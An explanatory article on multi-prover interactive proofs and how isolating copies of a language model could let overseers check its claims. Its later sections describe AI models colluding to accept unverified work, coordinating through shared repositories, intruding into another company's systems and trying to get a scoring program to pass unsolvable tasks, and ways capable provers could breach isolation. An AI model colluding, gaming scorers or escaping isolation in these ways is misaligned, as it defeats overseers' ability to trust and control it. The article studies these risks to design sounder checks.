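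Entangled provers can do better. Suppose they share two photons whose polarisation measurements match with probability cos²θ when made at angles θ apart. Prover 1 measures at 0° if its question is 0 and at 45° if it is 1. Prover 2 measures at 22.5° if its question is 0 and at −22.5° if it is 1. In the three cases that call for matching answers, the angles differ by 22.5°, so the answers match with probability cos² 22.5°, or about 85%. When both questions are 1, the angles differ by 67.5°, and the answers differ with the same probability. The provers therefore succeed about 85% of the time, which is the most any entangled strategy can achieve.

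Each prover on its own sees a random bit, whatever the other prover was asked, so the provers cannot use the photons to send each other messages. They cannot use the box to send messages either, even though it would let them win every time.

Correlations of this kind are called no-signalling. If p(a, b | x, y) is the probability that the provers answer a and b to the questions x and y, the exact condition is that

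Σ_b p(a, b | x, y) does not depend on y, and Σ_a p(a, b | x, y) does not depend on x.

No-signalling provers could pass every round of the four-point colouring game, which would raise its value from 11/12 to 1. An imaginary box would give them the same random colour when they got the same point, and two different random colours when they got different points. Each prover would see one random colour in either case, so no information would pass between them.

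### What happens to the soundness proofs

The soundness proofs for isolated provers rely on prover 2 answering from a fixed table, or from one picked at random. Entangled provers' answers need not come from any table. They can win the CHSH game about 85% of the time, which is more than answering from tables allows, so these proofs don't automatically cover them.

Alikhani and colleagues thought their two-prover test probably withstands entanglement between the provers, but they didn't know. They describe a version with a third prover, which gets the same question as one of the others and has to give the same answer. This makes cheating harder because a particle that is strongly entangled with one partner can't be strongly entangled with another. But the existing proof requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ rounds, which would take some 67,000 years at a million rounds a second. Ma and colleagues ran 600,000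 rounds of the three-prover version in about two seconds, which showed that the equipment works but was far fewer rounds than security requires. They estimate that even with a more recent analysis, a secure run would take more than 1,600 years.

For now, they argue, a bank can reasonably assume that cheats have no entanglement to use, because a small card can't store entangled particles for long. The bank would have to review that assumption as quantum memories improve.

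Weng and colleagues designed a faster test for entangled provers. Prover 1 commits to the colours of all the points, and prover 2 reveals the colours at the ends of one random line. If both ends have the same colour, lying provers have to change one of them, which requires winning a version of the CHSH game with larger numbers. Even entangled provers win that game only slightly more than half the time, so they fail a round with a probability of about 1/(2 × 1,097), and about 220,000 rounds are enough. The experiment took 0.22 seconds.

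However, the proof doesn't establish the e⁻¹⁰⁰ bound for every entangled strategy. It assumes that the liars start each round from a complete colouring with at least one bad line, and use entanglement only to hide the fault. Weng and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that a solution to an NP problem is ordinary data, not a quantum state. But if the graph has no valid colouring, liars have no reason to start from a colouring, and *Practical Relativistic Zero-Knowledge for NP* notes that entanglement can beat the plain colouring test on some such graphs.

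Entanglement can help honest provers too. MIP* is the class of claims that isolated provers can establish if they may share entanglement. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage* recounts that its relation to MIP stayed mysterious for years, until Zhengfeng Ji and four co-authors proved in 2020 that

MIP* = RE.

RE includes the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. No computer can solve it for every program. But if a program stops, two entangled provers with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time verifier that it does, however long the program runs. If it never stops, they have only a small probability of convincing the verifier that it does.

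A proof that has to withstand every no-signalling strategy covers fewer claims. Such a strategy is a table of probabilities, and the ban on messages is a set of linear equations that the table must satisfy. Linear programming can therefore find the dishonest provers' best table. This takes exponential time because the table is exponentially large, so the provers can't establish anything outside EXP. Kalai, Raz and Rothblum (2013), in *How to Delegate Computations*, proved that they can establish everything in EXP if there are enough of them. *Non-Signaling Proofs with O(√log n) Provers are in PSPACE* (2019) showed that the limit is PSPACE with very few provers.

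| What lying provers may share | Best chance in the CHSH game | Claims that a verifier can check |
|---|---|---|
| Plans and random bits | 75% | NEXP |
| Entanglement, also available to honest provers | about 85% | RE |
| Any no-signalling correlation | 100% | EXP, or PSPACE with very few provers |

The last row matters for encryption, where a single machine can produce correlations that win the CHSH game every time. Nobody knows of a physical device that would let separated provers do this.

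### One machine, two keys

In 2000, William Aiello and three co-authors suggested replacing the isolated provers with one machine that can't read its questions. The verifier encrypts each question under a separate key and sends them all to the machine. With homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, the machine can answer each question without decrypting it. The answers are encrypted too, and only the verifier can read them.

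Encrypting each question under its own key prevents the machine from passing messages between its two roles. If the machine could make its first answer depend on the second question, someone with only the first key could decrypt that answer and learn something about the second question, which a secure encryption scheme rules out.

But the same argument doesn't rule out the correlations of the CHSH box. Each of the box's answers is a random bit on its own, and the pattern appears only when someone compares the two. Comparing them takes both keys, and anyone with both keys can already read the questions. The correlation therefore reveals no secret, so the security of the encryption doesn't prevent it.

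In *Spooky Encryption and its Applications*, Dodis, Halevi and colleagues (2016) showed that this danger is real. Under a widely used cryptographic assumption, they built a secure encryption scheme that lets a machine produce such correlations. The machine can output encrypted bits that each look random but whose sum modulo 2 equals any efficiently computable function of the hidden questions. If the function is 1 exactly when both questions are 1, the machine wins the CHSH game every time without learning either question.

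Aiello and colleagues had no valid security proof for their method. Kalai and colleagues proved the method secure when it is applied to multi-prover proofs that are sound against no-signalling provers. They also constructed such proofs for long computations. The verifier then does work nearly proportional to the length of the input, and sends the machine only one message and receives one reply.

The theorem doesn't apply to the four-point colouring game, because no-signalling provers can always pass it. It also can't apply to all of NEXP unless NEXP equals EXP. If a verifier only encrypts the questions of an ordinary two-prover proof, one lying machine may be able to defeat the resulting protocol.

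### Asking the second question in the open

Asking the questions in turn avoids part of this problem. *Quantum Advantage from Any Non-Local Game* (2022) introduced a method for converting a game between isolated provers into a game with one machine, now known as a compiled game. *A convergent sum-of-squares hierarchy for compiled nonlocal games* (2025) sets out the steps for two provers:

1. The verifier picks both questions, encrypts the first and sends it to the machine.
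2. The machine replies with an encrypted answer.
3. The verifier sends the second question without encryption.
4. The machine answers it, also without encryption.
5. The verifier decrypts the first answer and checks the pair by the rules of the original game.

In the compiled version of the colouring game, the machine has to name a colour for the second point without knowing what the first point was.

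An ordinary computer is in nearly the same position as two isolated provers. We could save its state after step 2 and try each of the four possible second questions from that state, which would give a list of four colours. The list can't depend noticeably on the first point, because anyone could then use it to learn something about the encrypted question. The computer's first answer can't depend on the second point, because the computer gives that answer before it receives the point. A lying computer's chance of passing a round is therefore at most 11/12 plus a tiny amount that shrinks as the keys get longer. Its chance of passing 53 rounds with fresh keys is about 1%, as it is for isolated provers.

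Compiled games work for any number of players. With k players, the verifier and the machine exchange 2k messages. The liars may connect as many computers as they like, since together these count as one machine, but that machine must not have enough computing power to break the encryption. The verifier therefore relies on the kind of unproven assumption that Ben-Or and colleagues introduced a second prover to avoid.

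The argument about saving the machine's state doesn't work for a quantum computer, because answering one question can disturb the state and change its answers to the others. A quantum machine can also imitate entangled provers, so it can win the compiled CHSH game about 85% of the time, whereas an ordinary computer can't do noticeably better than 75%. A verifier could use this difference to test whether a machine is a quantum computer.

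The 2022 work didn't limit how well a quantum machine could do. *Bounding the asymptotic quantum value of all multipartite compiled non-local games* (2025) proved that, in every game, as the encryption approaches perfect security, the machine can do no better than isolated provers in the commuting-operator model, a mathematical description of entanglement that allows at least as much as the usual one. *Quantitative quantum soundness for all multipartite compiled nonlocal games* (2025) gave quantitative bounds beyond this limiting case. For the four-point game, the relevant bound against a quantum machine is therefore the value for entangled provers, not the 11/12 for provers with only plans and random bits.

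Researchers have since extended the method from single games to whole proof systems. *Compiling Any MIP\* into a (Succinct) Classical Interactive Argument* (2025) converts proofs by entangled provers into protocols in which a verifier exchanges ordinary messages with one machine. *A Modular Approach to Succinct Arguments for QMA* (2026) uses compiled games to give short proofs for QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation with Quasilinear Resources, from Compiled Nonlocal Games* (2026) uses them to let an ordinary computer check a quantum computer's work, with resources that grow only slightly faster than the size of the computation.

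## Language models as provers, and what isolation would require

Language models answer far too slowly for the speed of light to stop them from communicating before they answer, and running a large model on encrypted questions is still impractical. A developer who wants two isolated models has to separate their contexts instead, meaning the text and files that each can read when it answers. Researchers have run several experiments of this kind, but most measure how often a verifier is right on typical examples, which is a much weaker property than soundness.

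### Two provers with the same goal

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, compared one prover, two cooperating provers and two debaters on the same task. The verifier had to decide whether a short Python program correctly solved a programming problem. Each of the 4,877 problems had two solutions, and GPT-4o-mini had planted a subtle bug in one of the two. GPT-4o played the provers, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini played the verifier.

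In the version with two cooperating provers, both earned a reward when the verifier accepted the program, whether or not the program worked. Each prover sent messages to the verifier over a private channel that the other couldn't see. In each of eight training rounds, the models held conversations, and the researchers then fine-tuned them on the conversations that had earned a reward.

Every protocol made the verifier more accurate than a verifier trained alone. The gain was largest, at around 11%, with one prover and with two cooperating provers, so adding a second, cooperating prover made little difference to average accuracy. It helped more on the hardest cases. Hammond and Adam-Day ran the trained models ten times on each test program, and the number of programs that the verifier judged wrongly all ten times was lowest with two cooperating provers.

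Debate did less well, mainly because the verifier learned to reject too often. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that this task favours the debater arguing for rejection, who has to point to only one bug while the other has to defend every line. Debate improved when they replaced some of the verifier's guesses during training with the right answers, so the comparison depends partly on the training method.

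The ranking was different on a second task, in which the verifier had to tell whether two small graphs were the same apart from the names of their points. With a single prover it learned to do this almost perfectly, but with two provers, cooperating or debating, it didn't improve. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this to a simple method that solves the task with one prover but is harder to learn with two.

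The published conversations suggest that the trained verifier doesn't use isolation in the way the 1988 model does. In one conversation, about a program that works with continued fractions, the verifier asks one prover how a loop builds the fraction and asks the other whether the order of operations could cause errors. Both give reassuring answers, and the verifier accepts. Two dishonest provers could give these answers without risk of contradicting each other. To make use of the isolation, the verifier could ask the first prover for the values of several variables at successive steps of a run, check that each step follows from the one before, and then ask the second prover for one of those values.

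Hammond and Adam-Day prove that a verifier with real soundness corresponds to an equilibrium of their training game. In this equilibrium, the verifier commits to a strategy and the provers find the best joint response, which can use a shared random signal. They describe more advanced methods for finding such an equilibrium but didn't use them in their experiments, and they warn that their work doesn't yet guarantee safety.

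### Separated models in 2026

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, May 2026) tested models without extra training. The prover answers a graduate-level science question and supports the answer with three to five claims. The verifier, which keeps a separate history and never sees the prover's private reasoning, challenges the weakest claim. The exchange continues until the verifier accepts, rejects or runs out of turns. An answer counts as reliable if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

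With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier, 77% of the answers counted as reliable, and 84.2% of those were right, about 30 percentage points more than among the rest. A pair of GPT-5.4 models marked only 43% of its answers as reliable, and 97.6% of those were right. But on a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, the difference in accuracy between answers marked reliable and the rest disappeared or reversed for some weaker pairs.

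In the Claude experiment, about one accepted answer in six was wrong, although nobody had told the prover to deceive. Sedoc and colleagues say that the guarantees of interactive proofs don't carry over, because the verifier may miss a flaw. The verifier also has no second prover whose answers it could compare with the first's.

Guan and colleagues questioned separate copies of one prover by restoring its saved state before each question, but their prover was an ordinary program rather than a language model. They also replaced the cryptography in an existing proof system with restored copies, which made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. Nobody appears to have tested this method on language models that are trying to get a false claim accepted.

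### Collusion between models that check each other

Debate needs at least one model that will object to a false claim. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models fail to object in a simpler setting, where two copies of a model check each other's work over ten episodes. The rules allow a copy to accept its partner's work only if it has received the complete evidence. In the main test the evidence never arrives, so both should always reject. An episode counts as collusive if both accept.

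The open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B colluded in 65.0% of episodes before training and 1.0% (one episode out of 100) after. Ten untrained models from an earlier study colluded in between 14% and 85% of episodes on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the ten at the tasks themselves, colluded in 82%.

This collusion doesn't require a wish to deceive. A copy earns 10 points when its verdict matches the truth, and its partner's work is right about 87% of the time, so accepting without evidence earns 8.7 points on average, while obeying the rule earns 1.3. Luo and colleagues reduced collusion by training the model on a different reward, which depends on whether a verdict has the required evidence.

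The trained model solved its own tasks about as often as before training (86.5% of the time, compared with 87.0%). When paired with an untrained partner, it accepted without evidence in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when both models were untrained. But this training requires a program that can check whether the evidence arrived, and developers who train debaters to expose lies have no such program for most of the questions that matter.

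The two copies exchange messages throughout, so these results concern honesty, not isolation. They weaken the assumption that one of two capable models will object by default.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Two models may also fail to object because they are both wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of several hundred models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

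Kim and colleagues found that models agreed on wrong answers more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. Using different companies' models has only limited benefit, because the more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes matched, even after controlling for company and architecture.

Two papers from 2026 also report that different models make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasts on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *ClinEdge* tested seven AI systems on difficult medical cases. Most of the systems chose the same wrong option in 9 of 11 multiple-choice cases, and all seven missed the same second fracture on one hip X-ray.

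Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for pairs of models whose mistakes differ. They estimated how alike two models are by how much space a compression program saves when it compresses their writing together. They measured agreement on wrong answers across ten benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Among 38 models, agreement averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing dissimilar models therefore about halved the agreement beyond chance but didn't remove it.

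When two debaters share a mistake, neither challenges it, so it has the same effect as a joint lie. In a multi-prover proof, a shared mistake counts as a strategy agreed in advance, because training has already fixed what both models will answer. The soundness condition therefore covers it, as it covers every deliberate lie.

### Coordination without messages

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a stronger argument against using AIs to check each other in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on why advanced AI may be fatal. Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently capable AIs could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, without exchanging messages. For example, one AI might design a machine and another might check it for flaws. The designer could commit to sharing the gains with any checker that lets a harmful design through. A checker able to verify this commitment from the designer's code might accept the deal,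 even if their goals were quite different.

If that is possible, the assumption behind debate fails. Two debaters who would both gain from a false verdict can work out separately that neither should expose the other, even if the score itself is zero-sum.

It doesn't defeat the soundness of a multi-prover proof. Let s stand for everything that is settled before the questioning. This includes the provers' code and weights, the claim, any shared random bits, and every conclusion that either prover could reach by studying the other. If the verifier sends the questions q₁ and q₂, isolated provers give answers of the form

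a₁ = f(q₁, s) and a₂ = g(q₂, s).

The second prover can read the first prover's code and work out f(q, s) for every possible question q, but it still doesn't know which question the first prover received. Those answers are determined by s, so the second prover's own answer depends only on q₂ and s. Provers that reason about each other's code can therefore reach only strategies they could have agreed on in advance, and soundness holds against all of those.

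In the four-point colouring game, suppose the second prover gets point 2. It can work out that the first prover got point 2 with probability 1/2 and each of the other three points with probability 1/6. It can't learn more by reasoning, because the first prover's point depends on the verifier's private random choice. The best dishonest strategy still passes a round with probability 11/12, however well the provers understand each other. Two copies of one model don't need to reason about each other to coordinate, since they have the same weights and will tend to produce the same list of answers.

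Later in 2022, Eric Drexler took the opposite view to Yudkowsky's in *Applying superintelligence without collusion*. He argues that collusion is fragile, and that developers can prevent it by using several systems with different training, knowledge and goals, and by limiting what they remember and communicate. The measurements of shared mistakes are some evidence against relying on differences between models. A multi-prover proof needs the limits on memory and communication, and with them it works even if the provers are identical copies with the same goal.

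Yudkowsky's argument still matters in practice, because capable provers may attack the isolation. They could exploit a flaw in the software that separates them, or persuade an operator to pass a message between them. They could also work out the same secret code independently and use it to communicate through any leak. The theorem assumes a barrier but doesn't show how to build one that a superintelligence couldn't break.

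### Questions the provers can't predict

Suppose an AI system claims to have an exam timetable in which no student has two exams at once. This is a colouring problem, with exams as points, time slots as colours, and a line between any two exams that share a student. After the system settles on a timetable, the developer copies its state to two machines. The overseer asks one copy for the slot of one exam, and asks the other for the slot of either the same exam or an exam that shares a student with it. An overseer could read a timetable of ordinary size, so this method is worthwhile only for solutions too long to read.

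The copies may know exactly how the overseer's program works, but they mustn't be able to predict its random choices. A fixed list of test questions fails this requirement once the list is in the training data.

The verifier's choices also have to cover every place where a fault could be. In the four-point game, any false colouring must repeat a colour somewhere, and the verifier asks about each pair of points with probability 1/12. If a language model chose the questions, it might ask about some pairs more often than others. Suppose it asked about one pair in only 1 round out of 200. Dishonest provers who knew this would repeat a colour on that pair and pass 99.5% of the rounds. The verifier would then need at least 919 rounds, instead of 53, to bring their chance of passing every round below 1%. It is safer to draw the questions with an ordinary program and a good source of random numbers.

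### No shared memory, files or tools

While either copy is answering, it must not have access to anything the other can change. This rules out shared notes and folders, internet access, and tools that keep records between uses.

Barriers between AI agents have failed in practice. Luo and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated in an internal OpenAI security test communicated through a shared software repository. They then coordinated an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the agents were trying to get the test's scoring program to mark unsolvable tasks as passed.

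The verifier can also break the isolation. In one of Hammond and Adam-Day's debate transcripts, the verifier mentions one debater's explanation while questioning the other. This is harmless in a debate, but in a multi-prover proof it would pass information between provers that should be isolated. Choosing all the questions in advance prevents this.

The copies may share their weights, their instructions, the finished solution and random bits, because these exist before the questioning starts. Honest copies need to share the solution because they could contradict each other if they answered from different valid timetables.

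### A leakage budget

No barrier is perfect, so the overseer has to decide how many leaked bits the test must withstand and add enough rounds to compensate. If c bits leak in total, they multiply the liars' chance of success by at most 2ᶜ.

For the colouring game, this means 10,000 rounds keep the soundness error below 1% as long as no more than 1,248 bits leak, which is about 156 characters of ordinary text. If the provers shared a one-megabyte file that they could fill only once, the game would need about 64 million rounds. If they could keep rewriting the file, no number of rounds would be enough.

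Removing a channel is therefore much easier than compensating for it. The overseer can also narrow the channels that have to stay by requiring answers in a fixed format, such as the number of a time slot, and sending every question at a time set in advance. Long free-text answers don't directly help the copies reach each other, but they give a capable model more opportunity to influence a person who reads them and also deals with the other copy.

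### A check the overseer can make itself

Comparing the copies' answers only forces the copies to answer consistently. To find out whether the answers are true, the overseer needs a small check of its own, such as looking up in the enrolment records whether two exams share a student. Any false set of answers must fail this check in at least one place.

The overseer shouldn't use another language model for this check without good reason. Kim and colleagues found that when one model grades others, it overrates those less accurate than itself, because it marks shared mistakes as correct. A grader from the same family as the provers might also join in any coordination between them.

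People make mistakes too, whereas classical theory, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. If a person checking the colouring game got 1% of the rounds wrong at random, honest provers defending a true claim would survive 53 rounds only about 59% of the time.

The overseer can solve this problem by playing more rounds and tolerating a few failures. With 200 rounds and up to seven failures allowed, the chances of rejecting a true claim and of accepting a false one are both below 1%. This assumes that the mistakes are random. If the provers know which kinds of case a person tends to misjudge, they can put the faults there, and adding rounds won't help.

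### Asking two copies the same question

A common way to check an AI system is to ask it the same question in two separate conversations and trust the answer if the replies match. A false claim can pass this check every time, even though the check looks like a two-prover test.

In the timetable example, the overseer asks each copy whether the timetable is free of clashes, and both say yes. Because both get the same question, each knows what the other was asked, which is the one thing isolation was supposed to hide. Even a barrier that leaks no bits between their contexts doesn't help. The overseer also hasn't checked any part of the timetable. Two lying copies can agree in advance to say yes, so the soundness error is 1, however many times the question is repeated.

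Asking both copies for the slot of one randomly chosen exam is no better, because this is the equality test from the four-point game, which is useless on its own.

Matching replies are still some evidence against accidental errors. Suppose two different models are both right on 80% of questions and both wrong on 10%, and they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong. They then agree on 86% of the questions, and about 93% of the answers they agree on are right. That figure is useful for everyday work, but it is an average over ordinary questions and doesn't apply to a question on which the models have a reason to lie or share a blind spot.

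### What present systems can meet

The table shows how far three common arrangements meet the requirements.

| Requirement | Two offline copies run by the overseer | Two sessions with a company's hosted model | A team of agents with shared tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable questions | yes | yes | yes, if the agents can't read the overseer's files |
| Separate contexts | yes | only if the company keeps them apart | no |
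| Known limit on leakage | yes, with fixed timing and short answers | only if the company enforces one | no |
| Local check | only for some claims | only for some claims | only for some claims |

An AI company can meet the first three requirements today for a model it runs itself. It can load the same weights on two machines, disconnect them from the network and from each other, and use a simple program to send the questions. A customer using a hosted model can't confirm any of this, which is the limitation Czerner and colleagues warned about.

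The local check is the hardest requirement to meet, and better hardware won't supply it. We have one for claims whose rules are fully written down, such as the result of a long computation or a proof in logic. We partly have one for tasks that combine many human judgements, if a fair number of errors wouldn't change the result. For a claim such as "this research plan contains no sabotage", nobody knows how to write down rules that every false defence would have to break somewhere.

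Where a check exists, honest models still have to be able to pass it. A model that gives the wrong slot for one exam in a hundred will sometimes fail even when its timetable is valid. The developer can avoid most of these errors by having the model save its solution in a file and giving each copy of the model its own read-only version. This doesn't weaken the test, because the file counts as part of the pre-agreed strategy.

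Luo and colleagues note that limiting what agents remember reduces collusion but makes them less useful on long tasks. A multi-prover proof needs isolation only during the questioning, so agents could keep their shared tools and memory while they work. For example, a team of agents could work together for a week, and the developer could then freeze the result, copy it to two disconnected machines and question the copies there. This would test what the agents claim about their work but come too late to stop anything they had done during the week.
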